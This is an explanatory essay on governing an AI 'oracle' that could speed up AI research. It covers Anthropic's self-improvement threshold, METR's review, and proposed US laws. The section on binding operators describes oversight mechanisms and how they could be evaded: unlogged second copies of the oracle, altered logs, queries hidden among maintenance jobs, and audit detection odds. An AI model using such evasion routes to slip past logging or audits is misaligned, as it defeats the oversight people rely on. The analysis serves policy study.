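
Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

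By this measure, one very good answer from an oracle could double a year's progress. A method that made training ten times as efficient, on top of a normal year's gains, would give 90-fold growth. That might still not cross the threshold, because a single jump isn't evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

A laboratory could also depend on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI that only made up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and an oracle's ideas restored it, the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then does the same. It admits that this has been hard to define.

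Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to improve its security, log all critical AI-development activities, examine its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish the findings with an outside review. It promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

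The first promise resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where a team gives up some of its lead to improve safety and stops when the lead runs out. The promise is sensible for a company that expects to be overtaken, but it gives no protection in a close race, when companies would be most tempted to ask an oracle for help.

OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Its top threshold for self-improvement included AI that, for several months, produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

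### METR's review of Anthropic's threshold

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The central estimate in the private version of its report was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

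In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own view.

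The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical effect on danger, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. The measurements were ambiguous, and Anthropic chose the interpretation under which the threshold had not been crossed. The dispute shows how much discretion a company has when it judges whether its own threshold has been met.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, which METR went on to investigate.

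### What Anthropic kept from its rivals

Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's November assessment to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted by METR. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

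So Anthropic believes that some knowledge about AI design is valuable enough, and perhaps dangerous enough, to keep from its competitors while its own staff use it. An oracle's operators might well do the same, questioning it freely and keeping the answers secret.

Guarding the answers slows the spread of cheaper training methods to groups that may be less careful, and in the race model it preserves the leader's margin for safety. But it also makes outside scrutiny harder. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Showing the evidence privately to a regulator would avoid most of this conflict. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

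What a review reveals also matters. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger, but the model doesn't cover knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise. An inspector could report that a laboratory asked no forbidden questions this month without revealing how good its models are. The headline finding of METR's assessment, by contrast, was that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. That was important for the public to know, but Anthropic's competitors will also have noticed it.

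### Ways to bind the operators

Operators who want to hold back could make it harder for themselves to change their minds, and outsiders could impose limits on them. The main methods differ in who could break them and how anybody would find out:

| Method | Who could break it | How others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | The company's leaders, by ignoring or rewriting it | A changed text, or a complaint from staff |
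| Outside approval of questions | Operators who use a second copy of the oracle, or approvers who give in to pressure | More answers than approvals, or an approver who objects in public |
| Logged queries | Anybody who can bypass the log or alter it | Chip use that the log doesn't explain, or a failed check on the log |
| Law | A company that conceals its questions, or one in another country | Whistleblowers, inspections and subpoenas |
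| Verified agreement between states | A government, or a laboratory that it protects | Inspectors, chip and electricity records, and spies |

**Written commitments** are the easiest to adopt and to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't ensure that they were safe. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

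An Anthropic employee defended the change in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a promise with an escape clause still influences people, many of whom won't have read the clause.

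The change was at least public. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a list of changes, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. A company that broke its policy in secret would be harder to catch. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, gives the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. These arrangements would work for a promise about oracle questions only if enough of the staff knew what people had asked.

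Requiring outside approval would take the final decision away from the laboratory. A panel could hold a digital key, and the oracle would answer an AI-design question only after the panel had signed it. The panel could adopt the nine-tenths vote of 2012 as its rule. Its members would need to understand the questions, so they would have to come from a small group of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

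A body with the power to intervene may also not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside review of the risk reports. It had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The METR assessment went ahead because Anthropic invited it, and Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests for information. An approval panel would need the power to stop a question without the operators' consent.

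Logs let somebody discover a question after it has been asked, though they don't prevent it. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. An oracle's operators could do the same with every question and answer. Each evening they could also calculate a cryptographic hash, a short number that depends on every character in the log, and send it to an outside auditor. The auditor couldn't learn anything about the questions from the hash, but if anyone later altered the log, it would no longer match the hash.

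How well this works depends on who reads the log. Suppose operators ask 100,000 questions in a year, of which 20 break the rules, and human auditors read a random 5 per cent. The chance that they find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If the operators ask only one forbidden question, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent. Random checks are therefore fairly good at exposing a habit but not at finding a single decisive question. An AI could read the entire log, but like any filter, it would have difficulty recognising a dangerous question about AI design.

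The operators could also run a second copy of the oracle without logging it. Auditors might detect this by comparing the log with chip use. If the logged answers account for 1,000 hours of computing and the chips ran for 1,200, 200 hours are unaccounted for. But one question might take only a few minutes, which would be easy to hide among maintenance and failed jobs.

Laws have the advantage that a company can't repeal them when a competitor gets ahead. Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order restricted who could use the models, but not what the remaining users could ask. The same article mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National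 Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses a company's AI for its own security may be reluctant to restrict the company, or may exempt its own agencies.

**Agreements between states** could cover laboratories that no single country's laws can reach. Anthropic compares the problem to arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty showed that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but only after decades of building trust and inspection systems. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and their chips have many other uses.

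A question to an oracle is even easier to hide, so inspectors would do better to look for what people build with the answer. A treaty might ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which need many chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. But an answer that made training ten times as efficient would in effect raise this limit tenfold. Governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved, but they might not know about an improvement that a laboratory kept secret.

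### Proposed laws in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As of early December, it had not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

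The bill would ban superintelligent systems, including those that only answer questions, so operators could not legally build a superintelligent oracle, let alone ask it how to train a better model. People who hope that an oracle will help design safe agents would object that the ban removes a possible solution along with the danger. The bill's supporters could answer that nobody has yet shown how to build such an oracle safely.

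The libertarian magazine Reason raised a different objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). As the title indicates, it thinks the ban would cover existing systems. Any law that tries to act early faces this difficulty. If the listed traits are rare today, the ban may come into force too late, and if they are common, it will prohibit products that millions of people use.

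In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the same article. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

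A US law of either kind would leave foreign laboratories free to continue, and American companies would argue that it let those laboratories take the lead. This objection is weaker if American laboratories are well ahead, because the United States could use the time their rivals need to catch up to negotiate an agreement. It is stronger if several countries are close behind, or if a foreign laboratory could steal the leading models.

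The narrower ban comes closer to covering questions to an oracle about AI design, but its effect would depend on how Congress defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition covered any substantial help from AI in building better AI, the ban would prohibit much of laboratories' daily work, including having Claude write most of Anthropic's code. If the definition covered only AI systems that build their successors without human involvement, an oracle's operators could comply by having an engineer read the answer and implement the new training method on another computer.
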